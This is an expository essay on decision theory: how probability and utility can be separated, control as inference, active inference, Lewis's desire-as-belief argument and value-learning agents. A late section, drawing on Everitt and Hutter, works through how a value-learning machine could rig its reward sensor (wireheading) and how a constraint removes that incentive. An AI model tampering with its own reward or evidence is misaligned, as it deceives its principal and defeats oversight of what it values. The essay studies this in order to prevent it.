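Bolker proved that an agent satisfying these axioms has a probability P and a desirability D that represent its ranking, but that the pair is usually not unique. Another pair represents the same ranking exactly when

P′ = P × (cD + d) and D′ = (aD + b) / (cD + d)

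for some numbers a, b, c and d. These numbers must meet three conditions: ad − bc is positive, cD + d is positive for every proposition, and cD + d equals 1 for the proposition that is certain to be true. If c is 0, the formula reduces to the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility. Otherwise, the probabilities change too.

For example, suppose a farmer thinks her harvest will be poor, fair or good, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and desirabilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain proposition, that there will be some harvest, has a desirability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 0.65, then cD + d for the certain proposition is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.65 = 1, as required. The formula multiplies the three probabilities by 0.65, 1.15 and 1.65, and divides the desirabilities by the same numbers.

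| The harvest is... | Original P | Original D | New P | New D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.21 |
| fair or good | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.675 | 1.04 |
| fair | 0.3 | 1 | 0.345 | 0.87 |
| poor, fair or good | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| poor or good | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.655 | 0.61 |
| poor or fair | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| poor | 0.5 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |

Both columns of desirabilities fall from top to bottom, so the two pairs rank all seven propositions alike. But they disagree about the harvest. With the original pair, a poor harvest is the likeliest of the three, and with the new pair it is the least likely. Other values of c allow any probability of a poor harvest between 0 and about 0.77. (Bolker's theorem is about propositions that can always be split further, so three worlds only illustrate it.)

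The ranking does fix some probabilities. The formula multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same number, so it can change the ratio between two propositions' probabilities only if one is more desirable than the other. It also leaves unchanged the probability of any proposition exactly as desirable as the certain proposition. If the farmer doesn't care how a coin lands, and the coin has no bearing on her harvest, every pair that fits her ranking gives heads the same probability.

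It is easier to see why the formula works if we draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin that extends P to the right and P × D upward. The farmer's three harvests become the arrows (0.5, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4). The desirability of a proposition is the slope of its arrow, and we combine incompatible propositions with "or" by adding their arrows. We can stretch, slant or rotate the whole drawing without changing the order of the slopes, as long as we don't reflect it and every arrow still points to the right. The formula describes exactly these changes. In the example, it slants the drawing, and the arrows become (0.325, 0), (0.345, 0.3) and (0.33, 0.4). Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* uses similar geometry, in which a ranking that satisfies averaging is impartial if and only if the measures that represent it span a plane.

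The vertical coordinate can also become a probability. If we add 1 to each of the farmer's desirabilities, divide by the new average of 1.7, and multiply by her probabilities, we get a second distribution, Q, with values of about 0.294, 0.353 and 0.353, which add up to 1. The ratio Q/P ranks propositions in the same order as D, so two probability distributions can express everything that a probability and a utility function can. Vladimir Nesov pointed this out, and added that the two can be mixed until it is unclear which one stands for beliefs. For example, the ranking stays the same if we replace P with the average of P and Q. P and Q still have different roles, since swapping them would reverse the ranking.

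### What would make the pair unique

Uniqueness returns if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. With the example's values of c and d, a proposition with a desirability of −2 would have its probability multiplied by −0.35, which is impossible. If some propositions are arbitrarily bad and others arbitrarily good, every value of c except 0 produces a negative probability somewhere. In the picture, some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so any slant tips one of them over to the left.

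However, utility can't be unlimited in both directions for an agent that distinguishes finitely many worlds, because such an agent has a best and a worst world. Savage's kind of theory excludes unlimited utility, because an agent could combine ever better prizes with ever smaller chances to form a gamble of infinite value. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank such gambles. Even so, Broome finds it unclear what feature of an agent's preferences would make utility unlimited in both directions, and calls Jeffrey's own condition for this opaque.

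The philosopher James Joyce proposed another remedy, using the agent's judgments of likelihood as additional evidence. If the farmer judges a poor harvest more likely than a fair one, the new pair in the table is wrong. One such judgment only narrows the range, since c = 0.1 and d = 0.93 would give probabilities of 0.465, 0.309 and 0.226, which keep the original order. A rich enough set of comparisons would fix the probabilities, as in the approach that goes back to Koopman.

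The remaining remedy is to require that the agent's acts make no difference to the probability of the states. The fruit-gathering machine shows why this helps. Before it sees any tracks, it gives the northern trees a 0.3 chance of bearing fruit, whichever way it goes. Jeffrey's theory also needs probabilities for the trips themselves, here 0.5 each. The certain proposition then has a desirability of 3.5, and c = 0.1 and d = 0.65 satisfy Bolker's conditions. Under the resulting new pair of probabilities and desirabilities, the trees have a 0.52 chance of bearing if the machine goes north and a 0.3 chance if it goes south. Going north now scores 3.16 instead of 3, and going south 3.81 instead of 4, so the machine still goes south. The new pair fits the machine's preferences only because it treats the machine's own trip as evidence about the trees. If the trees must have the same probability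 of bearing on both trips, c has to be 0.

Samet and Schmeidler turned this idea into a theorem that connects Jeffrey's theory with Savage's. When one of Savage's acts is fixed, as in the example of Eve's paper, the pairs of probability and utility that fit the agent's reports have the same probabilities within each consequence but different probabilities for the consequences themselves. Reports about many acts leave a single pair if the agent treats the same events as negligible under every act, ranks two events the same way under any two acts that agree on both, and judges the same events likelier whatever the act. To find that pair, an observer therefore needs to know the agent's attitudes to acts it did not choose, which is part of what Jeffrey had hoped to do without.

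Jeffrey's theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you will do them, so we cannot simply add a rule against treating acts as evidence. Broome illustrates the problem with a prisoners' dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nice, each gets 5, and if both act nasty, each gets 1. If only one acts nasty, she gets 7 and her twin gets 0. Suppose you think your twin has a 0.9 chance of acting as you do. Then the desirability of acting nice is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of acting nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nasty, and your choice has no effect on hers. Broome thinks this is a weakness if the theory is meant as an account of decision, but not if it is meant as an account of value, since it would be good news to learn that you were going to act nice.

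### Why divide preferences at all?

If many pairs of probability and utility functions fit the same preference ranking, it is unclear why minds should favour one pair. Wei Dai raised this question in a forum post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* He noted that people treat beliefs as more objective than values, and that some proposals depend on this difference. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, for example, an AI would work out what an idealised humanity would want, partly by correcting people's false beliefs while treating their values with more respect.

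Suppose an AI took the farmer's new probabilities and desirabilities to be her beliefs and values, and corrected the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while leaving the desirabilities at 0, 0.87 and 1.21. She was originally indifferent between news of a fair harvest and news that the harvest would be either poor or good, with equal chances. After the correction, the fair harvest scores 0.87 and the even chance about 0.61, so the AI would have made her averse to risk while thinking it had corrected only her beliefs.

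Wei Dai asked two separate questions. The first was why preferences have the structure of expected utility, and in particular why what someone prefers in one possible world doesn't depend on what would have happened in another. Savage's P2 expresses a condition of this kind. Wei Dai doubted that the threat of losing money was a sufficient explanation, because exploiting an agent generally requires it to have circular preferences, and an agent can violate the condition without having any. His second question was why people represent preferences with this structure using probability and utility in particular.

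Commenters on the post gave two main answers. The first is that a probability distribution and a utility function take less work to update than two probability distributions. If the farmer learns that the harvest will not be poor, she raises the probabilities of fair and good to 0.6 and 0.4 and leaves their utilities alone. With Nesov's representation, she would have to revise both P and Q. This is a good reason to keep one part fixed while evidence changes the other, but it doesn't favour the original pair over the new one in the table. An agent with the new pair also revises only its probabilities, and reaches the same ranking after any evidence.

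The second answer is that people who start with the same probabilities can exchange information more easily, because one can tell the other her conclusions without repeating all her evidence. This favours some pairs of probability and utility over others. If the farmer put the chance of a good harvest at 0.33 instead of 0.2, the number she gave a neighbour would partly reflect how much she wanted one. But the argument applies to agents that depend on one another's reports. A solitary self-improving system of the kind Omohundro described would have this reason only if its parts or successors exchanged reports in the same way.

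Other commenters doubted that the division reflects much about the mind. One suggested that people put whatever they know how to formalise into probability and leave the rest of their preferences as utility. Two others argued about a dog that gets hurt when it barks and then barks less. One thought the dog still disliked pain and had learned what barking leads to. The other thought the experience might only weaken the connections that make it bark, a change that is neither clearly a belief nor clearly a value. On that account, the dog has a cached value for barking.

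### Acting as if success were certain

Some engineers have chosen to put an agent's preferences into its probability model. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, this is called *control as inference*. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the standard version. For each time step, the designer adds a variable to the agent's world model that is "yes" if the agent acted optimally and "no" otherwise. The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward. Rewards are zero or negative, so the probability never exceeds 1. The agent then conditions on "yes" at every step, as though it had learned that it acted optimally throughout, and infers which actions it probably took.

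This works as intended when the results of actions are certain. The probability of each course of action is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the best course is the most probable. But when results depend on chance, a worse act can become more probable than a better one. Suppose a gamble has a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, while a safe act always has a reward of −3. The gamble's expected reward is −4.5, so the safe act is better. However, the probability of "yes" is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × exp(−5), or about 0.106, after the gamble and exp(−3), or about 0.050, after the safe act. If the agent considered both acts equally likely beforehand, it gives the gamble a probability of 0.68 after conditioning on "yes".

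The calculation favours the gamble because conditioning on success changes the odds of winning as well as the choice of act. Given that the agent gambled and did well, the probability that it won is 0.1 / 0.106, or about 94%. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can control the world's dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. Raising the stakes doesn't correct this, because if every reward were ten times as large, the figures would be about 0.1 for the gamble and 10⁻¹³ for the safe act, and the agent would be almost certain to gamble.

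Levine repairs this by holding the dynamics fixed. The agent matches the distribution it would get by conditioning on success as closely as it can, but it may change only its policy, not how the model originally predicted the world would behave. It therefore maximises its expected reward plus the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. In the example, the probability of each act becomes proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, so the agent gambles about 18% of the time. When it gambles, it still expects to win only 10% of the time. With rewards ten times as large, it would gamble about three times in ten million.

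The original version of this agent stores its beliefs and preferences separately. One term of the model contains the chance of winning and another contains the reward, and a designer can edit either. But the agent's beliefs do not update independently of its preferences, because a large reward for winning makes winning look more probable, much as in human wishful thinking. The fix therefore keeps the separate storage and changes only what the agent may revise when it imagines having succeeded.

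### Preferences as predictions

*Active inference* is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience that engineers have also used to build agents. The agent has a probability model of how its observations arise, and part of this model, called its *prior preferences*, assigns high probability to the observations it prefers. An agent that likes full baskets in some sense expects full baskets, and it acts to make that expectation come true. It does this by minimising a quantity called *expected free energy*. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treat this quantity as the negative of a value function from reinforcement learning and propose a way to learn prior preferences from experts.

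In the simplest case, where the agent can observe the state of the world directly, the expected free energy of an act is the divergence between the distribution over outcomes that the agent predicts if it performs the act and the distribution it prefers. The divergence is the average of log(predicted / preferred), weighted by the predicted probabilities. In the gamble, if the preferred probability of each outcome is proportional to the exponential of its reward, the preferred probabilities are about 0.947 for winning, 0.047 for the safe result and 0.006 for losing. The divergence is then about 3.05 for the safe act and 4.23 for the gamble, so the agent chooses the safe act.

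Writing preferences as probabilities therefore doesn't by itself make an agent reckless. The agent in this calculation still predicts that it would lose the gamble nine times out of ten. It has one distribution for what it expects to happen and another for what it wants, rather like Nesov's P and Q, and a designer could edit the preferred distribution without changing the predictions.

Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) nevertheless see a real difference between the two frameworks in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. Control as inference adds a separate variable for success and leaves the rest of the world model unbiased. Active inference builds the bias into the model of observations itself. In their view this "contaminat[es]" the model and removes a degree of freedom, since the same part has to represent both what the agent will observe and what it wants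 to observe. They tested this by putting the bias in a different part of the active inference model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. When the agent can observe the state directly, control as inference has exactly the same objective as this variant.

Agents built on the two approaches also explore differently. When the state of the world is partly hidden, an active inference agent gets credit for observations it expects to be informative, so it seeks out evidence. In control as inference, the agent explores only by acting somewhat randomly, but it favours states that produce unambiguous observations. Millidge and colleagues left open which approach is better. They associated the separate model with mainstream machine learning, and the biased one with theories of cognition that treat perception and action as one continuous loop.

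Later work has made the boundary less sharp. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from control as inference with partly hidden states. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classes active inference as a form of control as inference. Its model multiplies the usual terms for states and observations by a separate term for preferred observations. Even with this separation, an agent that used such a model to infer its actions by exact conditioning would again favour the gamble, by about 0.100 to 0.047. Whether the agent is realistic about its chances depends on what it may revise during inference, not on whether its designer calls the preferences a prior or a reward.

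### Does active inference include expected utility?

Some proponents of active inference regard expected utility as a special case of it. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) derives different decision rules by removing parts of the problem. If the state of the world is unambiguous, the agent brings its predictions into line with its preferences. When there is ambiguity but the agent has no preferences, it seeks information, as a scientist does when designing an experiment.

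In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) disputes the claim about expected utility. One example used by proponents is a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1 in one arm and a penalty of 1 in the other. The agent has two moves, cannot leave an arm after entering it, and can use its first move to look at a cue that shows where the reward is. Proponents had reported that an expected utility agent was indifferent to the cue. But guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and looking first is worth 1, so an agent that compares whole plans will look.

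Kuhn's own example is less damaging to active inference. A paraglider can attempt a mountain 1 km high with a 0.6 chance of success, or one 1.5 km high with a 0.4 chance. Failure leaves him in a chasm at height 0. The active inference agent is indifferent, because both attempts are equally uncertain and have an average height of 0.6 km. An expected utility agent whose utility is the square root of height prefers the lower mountain, which has an expected utility of 0.6, compared with about 0.49 for the higher one. But a designer could build that square root into the preferred distribution, and the active inference agent would then prefer the lower mountain too.

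Kuhn then shows how to get from expected utility theory to active inference. He takes an expected utility agent and penalizes it for moving away from its prior probabilities, to represent the limits on how much it can deliberate. The best distribution for this agent is proportional to P × exp(βU), where a higher β means the agent can deliberate more. With β = 1, this distribution assigns a 94% probability to winning the gamble, the same figure that misled the agent that conditioned on success. Kuhn's agent uses the distribution, which mixes probability and utility, as a target for its actions and keeps its forecasts separate. He assumes that the target does not depend on the act. The resulting agent behaves like an active inference agent when it can observe the state directly, and slightly differently when it cannot.

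### What the complete class theorem supports

Defenders of writing preferences as priors also appeal to the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) cites Wald's paper. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. The theorem connects admissible rules with Bayesian priors, as *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains. In the simplest case, with finitely many states and rules that may randomise, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior probability distribution.

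For example, suppose that a farmer who plants rice loses nothing in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, while a farmer who plants wheat loses 2 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. Both choices are admissible. A crop that lost 3 in a wet year and 4 in a dry one would be inadmissible, since wheat does better in both. Planting rice minimises expected loss for anyone who gives a wet year a probability above two-thirds. The theorem guarantees that every admissible choice minimises expected loss under some prior.

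But the prior we infer from the farmer's choice depends on the losses. If rice lost only 1 in a dry year, anyone who gave a wet year a probability above one-third would plant it. So a farmer who plants rice might be confident of rain or might not much mind a dry year. This supports the claim that a theorist can describe the same behaviour by adjusting either the prior or the losses, but it gives no reason to think that the farmer has only one of the two, or that either description would still fit if the price of rice changed. Wald's theorem also compares complete rules for responding to evidence, which an agent could adopt in advance, so it doesn't specify how an agent stores or revises anything along the way.

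### Agents that want what they predict

A few theorists fully identify utility with probability. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun (2009) required that rewards be real numbers, that more probable events be more desirable, and that the reward for two events together, such as drinking coffee and then eating a croissant, equal the reward for the first plus the reward for the second given the first. They proved that reward must then be a positive constant times the logarithm of probability.

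The result depends mostly on the third requirement. This requirement is plausible for histories that a system brings about itself, since a system that acts on its preferences makes the histories it prefers more likely, but it is not plausible for the weather. The farmer thinks a poor harvest is the most probable outcome and wants it least, so no single distribution can represent both her forecast and her wishes. In Ortega and Braun's model, an agent also gets more utility when its distribution matches what its environment does, so a farmer who fit the model would be better off correctly predicting a drought than being surprised by rain.

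Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use the same logarithm to model a neural network as a group of smaller agents. They justify this choice on the grounds that training rewards such networks for assigning a high probability to the training data. They start by giving each agent a separate probability distribution and welfare function. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probabilities to a power equal to its weight, multiply the results across agents, and rescale the products to add up to 1. An agent benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the combined distribution than under its own.

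An example with two agents and two outcomes shows the effect of making welfare the logarithm of probability. Suppose the first agent gives outcome A a probability of 0.2 and the second gives it 0.8. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.5. If the first agent wants A and the second wants B, both benefit, because the probability of the outcome each wants rises from 0.2 to 0.5. But if each agent's welfare is the logarithm of its own probabilities, the first must want B and the second must want A. Combining the probabilities then lowers each agent's expected welfare from about −0.50 to −0.92. Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes and logarithmic welfare, no choice of weights lets either of two agents with different beliefs gain without the other losing. With three or more outcomes, all the agents in a group can gain. The impossibility for two outcomes comes from tying welfare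 to belief, since both agents could gain when each was free to want the outcome it thought unlikely.

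## How new beliefs can change what an agent wants

Independent updating is easy for the fruit-gathering machine, because its designer gave the baskets fixed values and no evidence bears on those values. People seem different. Someone who has never cared about animals may start to care after an argument convinces her that their suffering matters. If that conviction is a belief, a new belief has apparently changed a fundamental preference. Designers can also build agents that must learn what to want. An agent that learns enough about the world may also have to abandon the concepts its designer used to describe its goals.

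### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In 1988, the philosopher David Lewis tried to refute "desire as belief," his name for the thesis that a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If we measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis becomes the equation D(A) = P(A is good), which must hold for every proposition A in every coherent state of mind. Lewis considered the thesis anti-Humean because it would make an agent's desires depend entirely on her beliefs.

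Lewis published a simpler version of his argument in 1996, and Williams (2010) derives it in detail in *Counterfactual desire as belief*. The simpler version uses Jeffrey's desirability of a proposition A, which is the average value of the worlds where A is true.

1. Learning A does not change the desirability of A. It rules out only worlds where A is false, and those never entered the average. This premise is known as *invariance*.
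2. After the agent learns A, the equation must still hold, so her desire for A must equal her new probability that A is good. By Bayes' rule, that is P(A is good | A).
3. Her desire for A has not changed, so P(A is good | A) must equal P(A is good). In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent.
4. They must also stay independent whatever else she learns. But some evidence destroys the independence.

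For example, suppose a farmer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her village will dam the stream and, independently, a 0.6 chance that a dam would be good. She then gives a 0.3 chance to the village building a good dam, 0.2 to it building a bad one, 0.3 to it turning down a good one, and 0.2 to it turning down a bad one. An adviser she trusts tells her that if the village turns the dam down, it will be turning down a good one. This rules out the last possibility, so she rescales the other three to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375.

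Her probability that a dam would be good has risen from 0.6 to 0.75. But if the village builds the dam, the chance that it is good is still 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. Her desire for the dam also stays at 0.6, because the adviser told her nothing about the worlds in which the village builds it. The equation fails because she now believes more strongly that the dam would be good but does not want it more.

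The argument works only if all four possibilities start with some probability, which is why Lewis allowed for trivial exceptions. Weakening the equation does not help much. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the argument also applies to near-equality and proportionality, because either side can become much larger than the other.

### Which premise to reject

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced the equation with a similar one in which the agent's desire for A equals her probability that A is good given that A is true. The farmer satisfies this equation before and after she hears from the adviser, since both numbers stay at 0.6.

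Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's answer. Lewis thought Price's equation amounted to wanting things in proportion to how likely they make an objectively good outcome, so all rational agents would share one ultimate goal. He found this view coherent, but he was trying to refute a different kind of anti-Humeanism. Campbell replies that each agent could have her own standard of goodness and still have desires that follow from her beliefs about what meets it.

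Campbell also defends the original equation, arguing that if it holds, the probability of "A is good" must always equal the probability that something good happens given A. Learning A then could not disturb the independence that Lewis's argument requires. But this defence needs a proposition whose probability equals a conditional probability in every state of mind, and Lewis argued in 1976 that there are no such propositions. Campbell considers that result controversial. Price's version is safer because it uses the conditional probability directly and needs no proposition to match it.

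Another way to revise the equation is to let goodness come in degrees. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome proposed that a rational agent desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and argued that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), by Bradley and Stefánsson, gives an example that Lewis's equation can't handle without degrees. Two friends, Ann and Bob, are drowning. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and you think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone. By Lewis's equation, the probability that saving both is good would have to be almost 2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Expected goodness can, so saving Ann could be worth 5 and saving both 10.

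Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggested three ways for the anti-Humean to escape the refutation. She could say that it applies only to hyper-idealised agents, deny that decision theory can express her view, or reject invariance by measuring desire with causal decision theory. Causal decision theory weights worlds by how likely they would be if A were made true, rather than how likely they are given that A is true. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald had not shot him, Kennedy would probably have survived. With causal weights, learning A can change how desirable A is, so the first step of the argument fails.

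Williams objects that the two kinds of weights agree for some agents, such as one who is certain about what causes what. Lewis's argument still works against the equation for that agent, and the equation was supposed to hold for every rational agent. Williams prefers to question the fourth step. Even if agents should always respond to evidence by conditioning, there may be some propositions that can't be everything an agent learns.

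Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance within Jeffrey's own theory. Like Jeffrey, they fix the desirability of the certain proposition, usually at zero, so that desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, you will not be very excited to learn that you will. As a proposition becomes more certain, its desirability therefore approaches zero. They add that another argument against the thesis, in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló-Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995), also relies on invariance. Rejecting invariance in this way does not threaten independent updating, because only the scale moves and, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, the ranking of worlds can stay the same.

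Hájek and Pettit keep the equation but deny that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the evidence. On one theory of ethics, the farmer who calls the dam good is reporting that she approves of it. Which proposition her sentence expresses therefore depends on her state of mind, and may change when she hears from the adviser. The probability that rose to 0.75 was that of the proposition the sentence used to express, and the one it expresses now could have a probability of 0.6. Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it "too easy," since in any one state of mind some proposition is likely to have the right probability.

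Their reply also makes it hard to explain disagreement. If the farmer calls the dam good and her neighbour denies it, each is reporting their own attitude, so both can be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. Even if this answer is correct, the belief that matches the farmer's desire is partly about the farmer herself, so the match would not show that learning about the dam can change what she fundamentally wants.

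Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, focus on the independence that Lewis thought impossible to maintain. They treat each possible world as a factual state paired with an evaluative state, which settles what is good. The world's probability is the product of the two states' probabilities. Factual evidence then never changes what the agent thinks is good, so "the village builds the dam" and "the dam would be good" stay independent. The adviser's remark is not purely factual, because it connects what the village does with what would be good. Bradley and List accept that such connections can exist, but argue that we should no longer expect invariance when they do.

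Their construction makes the desire-as-belief thesis consistent by preventing facts from bearing on value. The agent's desires are beliefs, but ordinary evidence cannot change them, and in this respect they resemble Hume's passions. If facts can bear on value, Broome's version is more useful. We can then describe the agent as having one fundamental preference, for whatever is good, and realizer desires for the particular things she believes are good. Evidence changes the realizer desires but not the fundamental preference, so independent updating still holds. But the fundamental preference has hardly any content, and almost everything that would let us predict what she will do is now in her beliefs.

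### Agents that are uncertain about what to want

Some researchers have proposed building AI systems with this structure. Daniel Dewey's *value learner*, from 2011, assigns probabilities to different utility functions as well as to different states of the world. It tries to learn from experience which function is the right one. In the meantime, it values each outcome at the average of the utilities the functions give it, weighted by each function's probability.

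Suppose a new fruit-gathering machine knows exactly what each field yields but does not know whether its owner cares more about quantity or ripeness. The north field yields a full basket of unripe fruit, and the south field yields half a basket of ripe fruit. The machine considers two utility functions:

| | North: full basket, unripe | South: half basket, ripe |
|---|---|---|
| Owner cares about quantity | 10 | 4 |
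| Owner cares about ripeness | 2 | 8 |

At first, the machine assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner caring about quantity and 0.3 to him caring about ripeness. Going north scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and going south scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2, so it goes north. Then it sees the owner throw away some unripe fruit, which is six times as likely if he cares about ripeness as if he cares about quantity. The weights become 0.7 for quantity and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for ripeness, or 0.28 and 0.72 after rescaling. Going north now scores 4.24 and going south 6.88, so the machine goes south.

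The original machine changed direction because it learned something about the trees, whereas this machine has learned nothing about the fields but now ranks the two baskets in the opposite order. If its preferences are over baskets, evidence has changed them. But the four numbers in the table and the rule for averaging them are the same as before. We can therefore treat "a full basket of unripe fruit for an owner who cares about quantity" as a complete outcome, which the machine values at 10 whatever it learns. Independent updating holds for these complete outcomes, but not for baskets alone.

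However, this description has the same problem of state-dependent utility, with the owner's wishes in place of the weather. If the designer doubled the values in the ripeness row and halved the starting odds on ripeness, the machine would make the same choices before and after it saw the owner throw away the fruit.

The designer also has to tell the machine what counts as evidence about the owner's wishes. The machine can check its predictions about fruit by going to the fields, but it can't learn from inspecting fruit whether throwing some away is a sign that the owner cares about ripeness. If the designer was wrong about this, the machine may become steadily more confident in the wrong utility function.

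### Why the agent must not steer what it learns

An agent that learns what to want may have an incentive to influence what it learns. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns about the true utility function from rewards. A person or program, which they call the principal, observes the state of the world and sends a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent receives the reward only through a sensor, which it may be able to tamper with. Researchers call such tampering *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

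Suppose the fruit-gathering machine now assigns a probability of 0.28 to its owner caring about quantity and 0.72 to his caring about ripeness, and he will grade whatever basket it brings back. An honest grade for the full, unripe basket would be 10 if he cares about quantity and 2 if he cares about ripeness. But the machine could rig its sensor to show 10 every time. If it did this and went north, it would see a 10, conclude that he cares about quantity, and value the basket at 10. A machine that judges its plans by the beliefs it will have afterwards therefore prefers going north with a rigged sensor to going south with an honest one, which scores 6.88.

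Everitt and Hutter prove that this happens in general. If the agent sees a reward of 10, every utility function it still considers possible must assign 10 to its current state. A value learner with no further constraint therefore scores each action by the reward it expects to see, exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does, so learning about utility gives it no protection from wireheading.

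The problem is that the machine expects to change its mind in a particular direction. With honest grades, it would have a 0.28 chance of becoming certain that the owner cares about quantity and a 0.72 chance of becoming certain that he doesn't. Its average probability afterwards would be 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0 = 0.28, the same as before. With the rigged sensor, it knows in advance that its probability will rise to 1. Everitt and Hutter compare the honest case to looking in a fridge. You should conclude that there is milk when you see it, not when you decide to look. Rigging the sensor is like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

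A single consistent set of beliefs would rule this out, because an agent that knew it had rigged the sensor would ignore the report. Everitt and Hutter's agent has two sets of beliefs. One predicts which rewards the sensor will show, and the other infers what honest rewards would imply about the utility function. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow an action only if both sets assign the same probability to every reward in every state that might result. Rigging the sensor fails this test, because the first set gives a grade of 10 a probability of 1 and the second gives it 0.28. They prove that, for every allowed action, the agent's expected probability for each utility function after the action equals its current one. The agent therefore judges outcomes by its current beliefs about utility, and the machine heads south.

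The agent can still benefit from information under this rule. If the machine could ask the owner what he wanted before setting out, it would go north if he said quantity and south if he said ripeness. It expects that plan to be worth 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 8 = 8.56, more than either trip without asking. The benefit comes from choosing the trip that suits the answer, and the machine cannot make either answer more likely.

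Rigging the sensor is a kind of wishful thinking, since the machine comes to believe that its owner cares about quantity because that would make his wishes easier to satisfy. The original machine could violate independent updating in this way only if it formed beliefs incorrectly, but a value learner can do so deliberately by tampering with its own evidence. Everitt and Hutter's constraint removes the incentive in a setting with one action and one reward, provided that the sensor is accurate unless the agent tampers with it. They leave open how designers should choose the initial probabilities so that the two sets of beliefs agree when the sensor is accurate. With several actions, an agent that used its latest beliefs about utility at each step would also pursue a different average of the utility functions each time.

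### Goals defined on a learned model

Another way to avoid wireheading is to have the agent value the state of the world directly. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as his model of the world represents them, so covering his eyes with a picture of happy dogs would not satisfy him.

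Hibbard's agent first looks for the single model that best explains its past actions and observations, favoring simpler models. It then uses the model to estimate how likely various hidden facts are, and averages the utilities of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a machine has left a full basket in a shed, and its model gives a 0.9 chance that the fruit is still good. If good fruit is worth 10 and spoiled fruit 0, the machine values the situation at 9, though it cannot see the basket. Taping a photograph of good fruit over its camera would not raise the value, because the model includes the fact that the machine put the photograph there. Hibbard supports his approach with two worked examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

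The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that she provide specifications, such as names, descriptions and pictures, that the agent can later match to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. But more than one structure might match. Suppose the designer specifies "ripe fruit" with photographs of red apples, and the agent's model has one variable for redness and another for sugar. Both fit the photographs, and the agent will want different apples depending on which it chooses. Evidence about apples may influence the choice by changing the model, but the agent also needs evidence about the designer's intentions to learn which variable she meant.

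### Moving a utility function to a new model

The problem is more serious if an agent has to replace the model on which its utility function is defined. Conditioning changes the probabilities of possibilities the agent already recognises. It does not specify what to do when the agent replaces the list of possibilities itself, so the old utilities may not apply to anything on the new list. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in 2011. To resolve it, he proposed finding a probabilistic mapping between the states of the two models that makes their behaviour match as closely as possible, then giving each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to.

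In a simplified example, a machine's old model divides fruit into sound, worth 10, and rotten, worth 0. Sound fruit sells 90% of the time and rotten fruit 10%. The new model divides fruit into firm, soft and mouldy, which sell 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Firm fruit sells as often as sound fruit, so it is worth 10, and mouldy fruit sells as often as rotten fruit, so it is worth 0. An equal mixture of sound and rotten fruit would sell 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of the time, the same as soft fruit, so soft fruit is given the value of that mixture, which is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

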